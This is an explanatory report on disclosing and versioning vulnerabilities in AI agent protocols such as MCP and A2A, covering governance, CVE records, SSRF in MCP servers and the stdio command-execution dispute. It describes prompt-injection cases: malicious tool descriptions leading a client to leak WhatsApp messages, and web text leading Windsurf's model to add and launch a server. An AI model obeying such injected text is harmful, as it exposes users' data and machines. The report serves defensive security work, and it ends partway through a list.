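# Vulnerability disclosure and versioning for AI agent protocol specifications

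## Agent protocols, their specifications and how vulnerabilities are recorded

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the next action, such as querying a database or booking a flight, and ordinary software carries it out. Developers at first connected agents to outside systems by hand, writing separate code for every pairing of application and tool. Agent protocols replace this custom code with a shared set of messages. Two prominent protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released as open source in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025 to connect agents to one another.

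Each protocol has a specification, the published document that defines how programs using the protocol must behave. Anyone may write such a program, called an implementation, and a great many people have. A software development kit (SDK) is a library that implements the protocol so that other developers need not. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, November 2026) puts total downloads of MCP's SDKs at 5 billion, more than 4.5 billion of them in the preceding year. Automated builds inflate download counts, so the number of separate programs behind that figure is unknown, but it is surely large.

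Security flaws in a protocol specification are hard to fix because the people who maintain the specification don't control the programs that implement it. When a web browser has a bug, its maker releases a patch and users install it. When a specification itself calls for something unsafe, every program that follows it faithfully is unsafe too, and the maintainers can change only the text. Each organisation with an implementation then has to notice the change, alter its own code and get its users to update, and some never will. This also makes the flaw difficult to report, because no single recipient can fix it and each additional recipient might leak it.

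### One tool call, from host to server and back

MCP divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the AI application that a person uses, such as a chat program or coding assistant. For each connection, the host creates a client, a component that talks to exactly one server. The server offers tools or data. It can be a remote service, or it can run on the user's own machine, where the client may start it as a local process and exchange messages with it over standard input and output (the stdio transport).

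Two pages of the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) for the roles and Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) for the messages, give the path of a call. With the weather tool that serves there as the example, it runs like this:

1. The client sends a `tools/list` request. The server replies with its tools, giving each one a name, a description in plain language and a schema for its inputs. The tool `get_weather` takes a city name or zip code.
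2. The model receives the tool list along with the user's question, picks a tool and fills in the arguments, say "New York".
3. The client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the arguments. The request also carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, because the current protocol has no sessions and each request has to stand alone.
4. The server runs its own code and returns a result or an error. It can also reply that it first needs something from the user, such as a username, in which case the client repeats the call with the answer attached.
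5. The client passes the result to the model, which answers the user or calls another tool.

Text from the server reaches the model twice along this path, first as tool descriptions and later as results. This is harmless when the server is an honest weather service. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers connected one client to both a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the client to give up the user's WhatsApp messages. This kind of attack, called tool poisoning, can work even when every message is well formed.

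The Model Context Protocol specification strictly defines message names, required fields and the form of errors, so one company's client can call another company's server. It is looser about how clients and servers should behave. It marks requirements with MUST and recommendations with SHOULD. Servers MUST validate all tool inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs, but the server's developer decides how to sanitise natural-language text. Clients MUST treat a tool's annotations, which are optional properties describing its behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Most other client precautions are only SHOULDs: asking the user to confirm sensitive operations, showing the inputs before making a call, checking results before passing them to the model, and keeping a log. The specification also states that "the protocol itself does not mandate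 any specific user interaction model". A host can therefore conform to it without ever asking the user's permission before a deletion.

The NSA has criticised this latitude. In its May 2026 guidance, it calls MCP's design "flexible and underspecified" and lists decisions left to implementers, including whether to require authentication, how long access tokens last and what to log. It says implementations vary widely as a result. The guidance predates the current July revision, which removed sessions and tightened authorisation, so its remarks on session security are partly out of date. Its complaint about human approval still applies. Probably no specification could close this gap completely, because a server that receives a well-formed request cannot tell whether a person looked at a dialogue box first. The NSA quotes MCP's own documentation, which states that the protocol "cannot enforce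 these security principles at the protocol level".

A2A shows the caller much less of the system at the other end. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains that the protocol assumes the remote agent is opaque, so the caller cannot see its tools, memory, model or plan. The caller does get an agent card, a file at a fixed web address that describes what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. The caller sends a message, and the remote agent either answers directly or opens a task, which passes through states such as "working" and "completed" and returns its output as an artifact. The remote agent may well call MCP servers to do the job, but the caller cannot see those calls. A company that delegates work over A2A can therefore read the remote agent's protocol version from the card, but it has to rely on the other operator's assurance that the tools behind the agent have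 been patched.

### Four layers and the people who control them

A flaw found in a running agent may originate in the specification, an SDK, a product or a single deployment, and a different group of people controls each of these.

Eight named individuals control the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification. The project's governance page lists six Core Maintainers, who steer the specification and vote on proposals every two weeks, and two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, who can veto any decision. Anyone may propose a change by writing a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). Maintainers keep their seats when they change employer, and no company is entitled to one. Anthropic gave up formal ownership in December 2025, when MCP joined the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation. The project is now legally a series of LF Projects, LLC, which must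 approve any amendment to the governance rules. The Agentic AI Foundation's board decides on budgets and on admitting new projects, but each project keeps "full autonomy" over its technical direction, according to the announcement of the move (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Someone who reports a vulnerability and wants the specification changed must therefore persuade the maintainers, because the board cannot order the change.

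A2A also belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation. Google donated it to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and it moved from the Linux Foundation's broader portfolio on 17 August 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). Before the move, a technical steering committee of eight companies ran the project, according to the Lossless Group's summary of its governance file: Google, Microsoft, Cisco, AWS, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM Research. More than 150 organisations, including direct competitors, back the protocol, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026).

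The MCP project publishes official SDKs and sorts them into tiers. Each SDK has its own maintainers, who make decisions in their area and escalate to the Core Maintainers when necessary. At the release of the current revision, Model Context Protocol (2026) listed four SDKs in Tier 1 (TypeScript, Python, Go and C#). All four supported the revision that day, and Rust support followed in beta. The Model Context Protocol blog reports that the Ruby SDK has since reached version 1.0 and meets the requirements for Tier 2. Developers can also use unofficial libraries, such as FastMCP, or implement the specification directly. A patch to the four Tier 1 SDKs would therefore reach a large share of MCP programs, but only once their developers update, and it would not reach programs that don't use those SDKs.

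A product is a finished program that a company or volunteer offers to others. Examples include platforms such as Amazon Bedrock AgentCore and Microsoft Foundry, and tools such as the Figma and Supabase servers. A product's maker can patch it without anyone else's agreement. For example, MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers under development, had a vulnerability that let attackers run code on a developer's machine. Version 0.14.1 fixed it, and other makers didn't need to change their products.

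A deployment is a running copy of the software, with its settings, passwords and network. The operator is responsible for it and can create a vulnerability even when nobody upstream made a mistake. The NSA gives the example of a simple weather server that someone deploys without restrictions and later repurposes to handle sensitive information about people at the location. A patch from the SDK's maintainers would not fix that problem.

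### The revisions of MCP

MCP labels each revision of its specification with a date. There have been five:

- 2024-11-05
- 2025-03-26
- 2025-06-18
- 2025-11-25
- 2026-07-28 (current)

No later revision existed in early December 2026. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) announces a schedule of two releases a year, with the next targeted for 30 March 2027. It also says that if an SDK is late, the project will document the gap and publish the specification anyway. Some libraries may therefore not implement a new specification when it is published, at least for a while.

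According to its versioning page, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) labels each revision with the date of the last change that broke backward compatibility. This is consistent with the date of the first revision, which is almost three weeks before the public launch on 25 November 2024. Past revisions are "final" and no longer change, but the current one may still receive compatible edits under the same date. An advisory that lists only "MCP 2026-07-28" as affected therefore does not identify an exact text, because the wording in December may differ from the wording in July. A2A uses version numbers instead. Version 1.0, its first stable version, dates from March 2026, and many agents still support 0.3 alongside it.

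### What counts as a vulnerability, and who hears of it first

Most of the software industry tracks publicly disclosed security flaws through the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, a voluntary international effort. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability in two ways. It is either "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited", with harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a set of conditions or behaviours that permits "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The first definition fits a protocol somewhat awkwardly because a specification isn't installed like a product, although the rules do cover flaws that come from using one. The second fits better. For an MCP tool, the explicit policy might be a MUST requirement in the specification, and the implicit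 one might be just the user's expectation that a weather tool won't access their messages. People can disagree about such an expectation in a way they can't about a buffer overflow, and this causes much of the difficulty with agent protocols.

Each vulnerability in the catalogue has a CVE ID containing a year and a number, such as CVE-2025-49596 for the MCP Inspector flaw. The ID lets a researcher, a vendor and a hospital's IT department confirm that they are referring to the same flaw. Its CVE Record must name at least one product as affected or possibly affected and give the type or cause of the flaw. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the IDs and publish the records. Many CNAs are software suppliers that cover their own products; others are open-source foundations, research groups or national response teams. Each may act only within a scope that the CVE programme has approved.

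An advisory is a public notice that tells users about a vulnerability, the affected versions and the remedy. A supplier that is a CNA must publish this kind of information where anyone can read it without logging in. The advisory overlaps with the CVE record, but scanners and databases use the record, while administrators who need to fix a server use the advisory.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, and everyone publishes at an agreed time. The period of secrecy before publication is called the embargo. When many parties need to know, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) may contact them and set the schedule. The CVE Program lists an embargo and an agreed publication date among the common elements of a disclosure policy, but it does not require its members to adopt a particular policy.

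Two other approaches are full disclosure and no disclosure. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes the details to everyone at once, without warning the makers. Users can switch the feature off immediately and no vendor can suppress the report, but attackers also learn of the flaw before a patch exists. Under no disclosure, the finder or the maker keeps the flaw secret permanently, perhaps fixing it silently. If a CNA has assigned a CVE ID to a vulnerability that nobody discloses, the CNA must reject the ID.

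The number of implementers changes how these options compare. A company that runs a single online service can repair it silently, and its customers may be no worse off. If the maintainers of a specification fixed a flaw with an unexplained edit, independent implementers would have no reason to update quickly. Their users would stay exposed, while anyone who compared the two versions could work out what had been fixed. Full disclosure tells attackers about the flaw while every implementation is still vulnerable. Coordinated disclosure is therefore the natural choice for a protocol, as it is for any document with many independent implementers. However, an embargo is also hardest to keep in these cases, because many people need to know about the flaw and, with an open specification, nobody has a complete list of them.

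## Locating the flaw and choosing whom to tell

Someone who finds a flaw in an agent system has usually seen it in one program, but the cause may lie in another layer, which other people control. Four questions, taken in order, sort out most cases:

1. Can any conforming implementation avoid the flaw? If none can, the specification is defective and its maintainers should hear first. One safe implementation that breaks no rule is enough to clear the specification of this charge.
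2. Is the specification silent, or is the safeguard optional? If so, careful developers are safe and the others aren't. The makers of the affected programs need a private report, and the specification's maintainers need a proposal for better wording.
3. Does the specification require a safeguard that the SDK omits? The report should then go to the SDK's maintainers, because programs built on their library probably share the flaw.
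4. Is only one product wrong? Its maker is the right recipient, or its operator if the trouble is in the settings.

More than one answer can apply, and then the report has more than one recipient.

Few flaws make every conforming implementation unsafe. A hypothetical example is a rule requiring clients to send the user's access token to any address a server names, since no client could obey it safely. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, contains a real borderline case. Before a client can log in to a remote server with OAuth, the authorisation standard that MCP uses, it must fetch URLs to discover where to log in, and a malicious server may have chosen those URLs. A conforming client can avoid the attack by checking where each URL leads and refusing addresses inside a private network, though it may then fail in a company whose login server is internal. The complaint is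 therefore about a missing or optional safeguard, even though the protocol itself calls for the fetch.

### One flaw in five unrelated servers

The attack in that example is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets a program to send a request that the attacker couldn't send directly. A server inside a company's network can reach internal databases, and one on a rented cloud machine can often reach an address that returns the machine's credentials. If a tool on such a server fetches any URL it receives, anyone who can influence the URL can send requests to the same places.

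Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin found server-side request forgery (SSRF) in MCP servers belonging to Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's interministerial digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. According to Mohiuddin, all five have fixed it. The servers all built an outbound request from a URL, path or endpoint without checking its actual destination, though the particular mistakes differed.

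Google's server, MCP Toolbox for Databases, cleaned user-supplied parameters. But its HTTP client followed redirects without restriction and never checked the destination IP address, according to the official CVE record, MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026). A crafted path could therefore redirect the request to an internal machine. The flaw, CVE-2026-14540, affects versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0, and Google rated its severity at 8.0 out of 10. The fix adds lists of allowed and blocked IP ranges and guards against DNS rebinding, in which a domain name points to a harmless address during the check and to an internal one moments later.

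JPMorgan's documentation-search server had two tools that fetched content. One checked the domain against an allowlist, and the other fetched whatever URL the caller gave it. JPMorgan had forked the component from an AWS project that never fetched callers' URLs, so the bank's own changes seem to have introduced the flaw. The bank confirmed the finding, which Mohiuddin rates as medium severity, and deployed a fix. Weaviate now restricts the endpoint settings of its Google module to Google's API hosts. DINUM's server, which gives access to France's open-data platform, had fetched URLs that others supplied.

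Google is the only maker that has publicly documented its case thoroughly, and its advisory credits Mohiuddin. Stanciuc's account of the other cases relies mostly on an update he published himself. He also says five US federal MCP servers, including one for Veterans Affairs claims, still had open findings in early October 2026.

A conforming server can avoid the flaw, as the AWS project and the JPMorgan tool with the allowlist did. But the specification doesn't detail the duty to validate inputs, so a developer who checks only that the URL is well formed could claim to have met it. Meiri, who leads AI security research at the network company Akamai, argues that the July 2026 revision put even more of the responsibility for security boundaries on developers.

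An SDK patch wouldn't help here, because the official SDKs carry messages between client and server, while the dangerous fetch happens in the server's own code. In Google's case, that was the Toolbox's HTTP client. More than one product is at fault, so Mohiuddin was right to send each maker a separate report. MCP's maintainers need a proposal for clearer wording, but that is less urgent.

Only Google needed to be told about two other flaws in its Toolbox, because MCP's specification did name an adequate safeguard. It includes a warning that servers should check the Origin header, which identifies the website behind a browser's request, to defend against DNS rebinding. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-11624*, the Toolbox gave users no way to validate the host before version 0.25.0. Google then added a setting for allowed hosts beside the one for allowed origins. Both accept everything by default,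 with a warning at startup. GitLab's *CVE-2026-9739* (2026) reports that Google had also left in place a hardcoded header that permitted every origin, which exposed users who connected through an older transport under the 2024-11-05 revision. If the omission had been in an official SDK, the report would have belonged with that SDK's maintainers.

### Whether recurrence shows a structural cause

Mohiuddin thinks the five reports are evidence of a structural problem, not five separate mistakes. He argued this in May 2026 and predicted that teams with no code or owner in common would all produce the same flaw. When they did, he said his argument was no longer a guess.

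The prediction would also have come true if MCP had nothing to do with the flaw. SSRF is old and common in web software, and if developers everywhere forget to check URLs, developers of MCP servers will too. *MCP server vulnerabilities*, by the web-testing company PortSwigger, describes an MCP server as a web API, "subject to the same vulnerabilities as any other API". Barnes (2026), in *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes*, reports that the same mistake occurred outside MCP, where two chat adapters in the AI toolkit of Laravel, a PHP framework, accepted file URLs from the client and fetched them unchecked. To find out whether MCP contributes to the problem, someone would have to test whether MCP developers make this mistake more often than developers of ordinary web APIs that also fetch URLs. None of the surveys of MCP servers discussed below makes that comparison.

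A second objection is that Mohiuddin chose the sample and has also written a scanner that looks for this flaw. His five hits give no rate unless one knows how many servers passed. But other people have found SSRF in servers outside his list, which weakens the objection. Forkast's *The Structural Cost of the MCP Security Crisis* reports that HashiCorp disclosed a case in its Terraform MCP server in late July. On 2 December 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) listed another in an independent project called mcp-fetch-server, with a severity of 9.2. The flaw does recur, but the cause of the recurrence is still unknown.

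Mohiuddin, listed as Anas Mohiuddin Syed, makes a better argument in an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) explains that an MCP server trusts that tool arguments come from an authorised host which has vetted them. In fact a language model composes the arguments, and anyone who can get text in front of the model can influence them. Developers of web forms know that strangers will fill them in, but developers of MCP servers may well picture a friendly assistant, which would explain why competent teams skip a check that they make elsewhere. This explanation is plausible, and Google's CVE record does mention a malicious prompt as one possible route of attack, but nobody has measured how much difference it makes.

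The current revision of the MCP specification requires servers to validate inputs and control access, so the draft goes too far in claiming that the specification has no normative (binding) security requirements. A fairer complaint is that these requirements are too vague to determine how a server should handle a redirect. The five cases are a decent argument for clearer guidance, but they don't show that the specification itself is vulnerable.

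### How common the flaw is

Several large surveys of MCP servers used such different methods that their headline figures can't be compared directly. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) sent test requests to live servers on the public internet. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) searched source code for suspicious patterns. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also searched code, but counted a flaw only if a prompt led a real agent to trigger it with a visible effect. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collected flaws that had already been reported publicly.

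| Survey | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padilla | 414 live servers | Servers with an automated SSRF flag | 29 (7.0%) |
| Zha and colleagues | 10,121 servers | Automated reports of possible flaws | 27,123, of which 3,067 (11.3%) were SSRF |
| Shi and colleagues | 53 known flaws in 45 servers | Flaws by type | 3 SSRF (5.7%), 27 command injection (50.9%) |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 code repositories | Flaws exploited through an agent | 106, from three types including SSRF |
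| Kumar and colleagues | 222 Python servers | Servers with any mapped weakness | 191 (86.0%) |

Padilla's 7% is the closest estimate we have of a base rate for SSRF. For each tool that accepted a URL, the test asked the server to contact several addresses, including one that provides cloud credentials, then checked for a long delay or telltale content in the reply. In one confirmed case, the reply took 11.9 seconds instead of the normal 0.3. Delay is only indirect evidence, and Padilla hasn't yet measured how often the automated tests are wrong, so some of the 29 positive results may be false. The sample also excludes servers that run locally over stdio, which may be the majority.

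Zha and colleagues count reports rather than servers, and one server can generate many reports. Even if every SSRF report came from a different server, about 30% of servers would be affected, and the true share is probably well below that. The researchers checked 150 reports of all types by hand and confirmed 124. *MCP-38* repeats an industry estimate that up to 30% of tested servers have SSRF, but this is second-hand and far above Padilla's figure.

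Kumar and colleagues found weaknesses in 86% of servers, while Sun and colleagues found fewer than three exploitable flaws per thousand repositories. The gap comes largely from how they defined a flaw. A suspicious pattern in the code may be unreachable in practice, but a search that counts only flaws with a working exploit will miss some that another attacker could use. Sun and colleagues also looked for only three types of flaw. Anyone who cites a survey in a vulnerability report should say whether the survey counted suspicious patterns or working exploits.

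Command injection, in which input ends up as part of a command that the operating system executes, is more common in MCP servers than SSRF. It made up half of the known flaws that Shi and colleagues collected. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) narrows 119 CVE records to 24 genuine MCP vulnerabilities, and command injection is among the leading types. Researchers at Akamai found SQL injection, missing authentication and exposed data in three database servers. If recurrence in unrelated code were enough to blame the specification, the case would be stronger for command injection than for SSRF, yet hardly anyone would try to fix command injection anywhere but in the server's code.

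### Where to send the report

The MCP specification and every official SDK accept private vulnerability reports on GitHub. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, which summarises the SECURITY.md file in the specification's repository, asks reporters to open a security advisory on the affected repository and not to use public issues, discussions or pull requests. A reporter who can't tell whether the flaw is in an SDK or the specification can file with the SDK, whose maintainers will check the other SDKs and report any defect in the specification to its maintainers. The policy has exclusions, notably for some attacks between programs connected by stdio. It covers only the specification and the official SDKs, so a report about JPMorgan's server, for example, should go to JPMorgan.

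MCP also has a Security Interest Group. According to Model Context Protocol's page on the group, part of its job is to help people who have filed a private advisory but can't reach the right maintainer. Because anyone may join its Discord channel and it posts notes of its monthly calls, a reporter should ask the group only for a contact and keep the details in the private advisory. Once the affected makers have patched, the group is a good place to propose wording, because it writes MCP's Security Best Practices and passes proposals to whichever working group is responsible for the subject. It already lists SSRF in login discovery as a topic it shares with the authorisation group.

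The A2A project moved in August 2026, so a reporter should check its repository for the current private contact, since older guides may be out of date. Flaws are harder to diagnose in A2A than in MCP because an outsider who sees an opaque A2A agent misbehave can't tell whether the fault is in the protocol, a library or a tool behind the agent. The reporter should therefore tell that agent's operator first, and contact the specification's maintainers after reproducing the flaw in software the reporter controls.

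The IETF publishes many of the internet's basic specifications as numbered documents called RFCs. Agent protocols rest on several of them, including HTTP and OAuth, so a flaw found in an agent may turn out to lie in one of those RFCs. Unlike MCP, the IETF prefers reporters to write to a public mailing list, that of the working group responsible for the document. Reporters who don't know which list to use, or who think a public list unsuitable, can write to a private email alias. The directors of the IETF's security area read that mail, but they may forward the report to public lists, with the reporter's identity removed on request. Depending on the flaw's severity, the outcome is a short correction (an erratum), an updated specification or a new document.

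The IETF deals only with design flaws and unsafe operational practices in its documents. It leaves faulty products to their makers and "does not have a formal means to reach these parties". This helps explain its preference for public lists, since it agrees on its texts through open discussion and has no private channel to implementers for coordinating an embargo. Secrecy would be more useful for MCP, because patches to a few SDKs would protect a large share of its users.

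An Internet-Draft is a weak way to change MCP. Syed's draft is an individual submission with no working group behind it, and it expires on 3 December 2026. It uses the capitalised MUST of a standard, but it binds nobody, and the IETF doesn't control MCP's text.

The coordinator CERT/CC is the better choice when a flaw affects many vendors with no common contact, or when an important vendor doesn't answer. A single researcher can coordinate disclosure with five organisations that have security teams. Padilla prepared 68 advisories in about ten weeks and found that most recipients were individual developers, many without a security contact. Some patched within 24 hours, while others didn't reply for weeks.

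Sometimes there is no active maintainer to tell. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classifies more than half of 8,401 MCP projects as low-value or abandoned. In Shi and colleagues' collection of known flaws, repairs took 37.3 days on average, and unrepaired flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days. A reporter who gets no reply can contact the marketplaces that list the server, as Zha and colleagues did with MCP.so, Glama and Smithery.

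### What a report on a specification should contain

Maintainers can't test a specification by running it, so a vulnerability report has to show that the text itself, and not someone's implementation, causes the harm.

The report should first identify the exact clause and specify whether it is a MUST, a SHOULD or missing. For SSRF, the clause is the Tools page's requirement that servers validate inputs, and the complaint is that it doesn't cover redirects or the address a name resolves to. The report should also include the protocol revision and the date the reporter read it, because the maintainers can still make compatible edits to MCP's current revision. It should mention any older revisions that share the fault. GitLab's entry on the Toolbox is a good model because it limits the problem to one transport under one revision.

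The reporter should next demonstrate the flaw in two independent implementations, because a fault in one program may be an ordinary bug. Two programs are independent here if neither is a fork of the other and they don't share the SDK code in question. Both must follow every relevant MUST, or the maintainers can fairly reply that the programs violate the specification. The reporter should also look for a conforming implementation that is safe and disclose any they find, even though it weakens the case that the specification is at fault. The tests needn't harm anyone. Zha and colleagues, for example, worked on local copies in an isolated sandbox.

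Last, the report should propose new wording. In a usable example from Syed's draft, servers that accept URLs MUST validate the resolved IP address when they connect, which resists DNS rebinding. They SHOULD block private address ranges and SHOULD NOT follow redirects by default, but if they do follow one, they MUST check the new destination in the same way. This wording directly addresses the mistake in Google's Toolbox. SHOULD is the right strength for the block on private ranges because a company's internal search server has to reach private addresses.

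A rule of this kind is easy to implement badly. The December flaw in mcp-fetch-server was in functions named validateUrl and validateResolvedIp, so the developer had evidently tried to make the check. Shi and colleagues describe a similar failure in Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to text. Its first patch blocked private addresses, but a user pointed out that the filter could still be bypassed. Attaching test cases to the proposed wording would therefore help, such as a permitted URL that redirects to an internal address and a domain name whose address changes between the check and the connection.

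## Deciding whether intended behaviour is a vulnerability

Maintainers sometimes agree with every technical detail of a vulnerability report and still reject it because the software does what they designed it to do. In the biggest dispute over MCP so far, the security company OX Security reported that MCP's official SDKs run whatever command a server's configuration contains, and Anthropic replied that this was expected. Both sides described the software's behaviour in the same way, so more testing couldn't have settled the dispute. They disagreed about who is responsible for keeping untrusted parties from changing the configuration.

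### The stdio dispute

To use a local server over stdio, a host first has to start it. The host's developer gives the SDK a command and arguments, such as the Python interpreter and the name of a script. The SDK starts that program and exchanges messages with it, but doesn't check beforehand that it is an MCP server. In a technical companion to its announcement, OX Security showed that if the program isn't an MCP server, the SDK returns an error only after the program has run.

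This is harmless when developers write the command into their own code. But several agent platforms let users add MCP servers on a settings page and passed whatever the user entered directly to the SDK. On a shared machine, anyone who could reach that page could run programs with the platform's privileges. LangFlow, an open-source framework that IBM owns, gave a session token to any visitor, so an attacker didn't need an account. OX found more than 915 LangFlow installations on the public internet.

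Attackers could also reach the configuration on some platforms that offered only remote servers in their interface, because these platforms still accepted a stdio command if someone altered the request. In Windsurf, an AI code editor, hostile text from a website could lead the model to add a server to the configuration file, and Windsurf started it without asking the user.

According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, four OX Security researchers began the work in November 2025 and contacted Anthropic in January 2026. Nine days later, Anthropic updated the SECURITY.md file to advise caution with stdio adapters but did not change the design. OX told Anthropic it intended to publish, and Anthropic did not object. OX published *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* on 15 April.

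Anthropic's reasoning is less well documented than most of the coverage suggests. OX reports that Anthropic called stdio's execution model a secure default and held developers responsible for sanitising input. VentureBeat, which got no reply from Anthropic, found that "expected" was the only word the company had put on record. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, the guidance made developers responsible for securing their code, which fits OX's account.

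### OX's figures and the CVE records

OX estimated that up to 200,000 instances were vulnerable. VentureBeat reports that the researchers extrapolated this figure from about 7,000 servers they found with stdio active on public addresses. The estimate is nearly 30 times what they observed, and OX doesn't justify the multiplier in its announcement. OX also had a commercial interest in a large number, because it sells tools that look for this problem and used the announcement to advertise new checks for stdio configurations. Using stdio doesn't make a server vulnerable unless an outsider can influence the command. The figure is a rough guess at possible exposure, although VentureBeat's article ends by saying that OX "documented" the 200,000 servers.

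OX Security's direct tests, in which researchers ran commands on six live platforms, are better evidence. The researchers also went through more than 30 disclosure processes with the makers of affected software, but that number doesn't show how many reports were accepted as vulnerabilities. OX's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* includes a partial list of 13 projects that rejected the findings.

The announcement gives a total of ten CVE IDs, but its table contains only nine distinct IDs because CVE-2026-33224 appears beside both Bisheng and Jaaz. OX's advisory gives Jaaz a different ID, CVE-2026-30616. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-30616* (2026), a copy of the CVE record, confirms that the advisory is right. MITRE reserved the ID on 4 March and published the record, which describes Jaaz 1.0.30, on 15 April. Correcting the Jaaz entry brings the table to ten IDs, matching the stated total. In August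 the mistake was still in a version of the announcement headed *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*.

Bisheng's ID is harder to verify. Vulners' *CVE-2026-33224* (2026) describes it only from news coverage, and on 5 June Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46955* (2026) listed the affected product as "Undefined" and gave no severity. Most likely someone had reserved the ID but no CNA had yet published a record. Vulners' *CVE-2026-30625* and vuln.today's *CVE-2026-30617* (2026) name the same products as OX's table, Upsonic and Langchain-Chatchat respectively. The Langchain-Chatchat entry gives a severity of 8.6, which counts as high, while OX calls the vulnerability critical.

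None of the ten IDs belongs to MCP or its SDKs, and this has confused people. CVE-2026-30623 is the ID for LiteLLM, a gateway that programs use to call different language models. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) presented it as a flaw in MCP itself and told readers to patch or check every implementation. llmist's *MCP Security*, which documents the defences of one MCP client, likewise treats the ID as covering four official SDKs. Someone who relied on either page might search for an MCP patch that doesn't exist, or update LiteLLM and assume the whole problem was fixed.

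### MCP's trust model

The stdio transport is meant to start a program, and under MCP's design, whoever writes the configuration is trusted to choose which one. According to the Model Context Protocol project's security policy, "The SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox," so the SDK doesn't protect the client and server from each other. The two may run with the same privileges on the same machine. A malicious server can already run any code, because someone chose to run it, and a malicious client already controls the server it started.

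Maintainers treat some reports as ordinary bugs. If a flaw only lets one side of a stdio connection crash or hang the other, the reporter should open a regular issue. The flaw counts as a vulnerability if an attacker can reach the SDK's code through one of MCP's remote transports, or if it allows a sandbox escape. The policy also accepts reports of injection bugs, leaked tokens, authentication bypasses and access to another customer's data. SECURITY.md lists all the intended behaviours. Attacks between stdio peers are among those reported most often.

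OX's case doesn't quite match the one that the policy excludes, because the attacker is an outsider, not the client or server, and chooses which program the client starts. The same reasoning still puts the responsibility on the host, because if running a server means trusting it completely, the choice of server needs protecting, and the host controls that choice. OX might invoke the exception for remote transports, since the attack on LangFlow arrives over the web, but the request goes to LangFlow's own settings interface, which then calls the SDK, so it doesn't come in through an MCP transport.

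The behaviour was not secret either, since the specification, as Cantina points out, describes stdio as a transport in which the client launches a subprocess. Cantina places the trust boundary at the product that lets a model, a user or a writable file influence the command. Smimite argues in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory* that the technical finding behind OX's headline is narrower than a casual reader might assume. For comparison, nearly all ordinary programming languages have a function that runs a command, and when a website passes a visitor's text to that function, we say that the website is vulnerable, not the language.

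Many other makers sided with Anthropic when OX contacted them, and the list of rejections includes LangChain, FastMCP, Amazon and NVIDIA. Some said their product is supposed to let users run code, while others said it is only a transport layer or that the code runs inside a sandbox. OX concedes that a sandbox protects other users' data but notes that an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency.

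The makers of Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot saw no vulnerability because their editors required at least one user action before a change to the configuration. Windsurf required none, and it was the only editor to get an ID from OX's research. This is a weak test because, as VentureBeat argues, a click is not informed consent if the dialogue box doesn't show that approving the change will run a program.

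### The case for changing the SDK

The comparison with programming languages has a weakness. Developers can see the danger in calling a function that runs commands, but they may think of MCP's server parameters as connection settings. OX makes this point when it complains that the SDK gives developers no warning. "Developers are not security engineers," the researchers told ITPro, and they don't expect tens of thousands of them to discover the problem on their own.

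The record supports OX on this. Its advisory lists five earlier CVE IDs that other researchers obtained for the same underlying mistake, including the one for MCP Inspector. More followed after April. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-54149* (2026) describes how a user of MaxKB, an assistant for businesses, could import a tool file containing a stdio command. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-54449 Detail* covers LangBot, where any logged-in user could change the command. Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, told VentureBeat that "guidance is not an architectural control" and that when so many independent teams fail in the same way, the failure is no longer a developer's mistake.

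That is a good argument for doing something upstream, but it doesn't show that an upstream fix would work. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists four changes that OX proposed, and OX claims that a single change in the SDKs would instantly protect every program built on them. It wouldn't be instant, because developers would first have to update. The proposals also have problems of their own:

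- **An allowlist of permitted commands.** Flowise and Upsonic already had one, and OX got around both by hiding the real command in the arguments of a permitted program. An SDK's list would have to include general tools such as Python, which can run anything.
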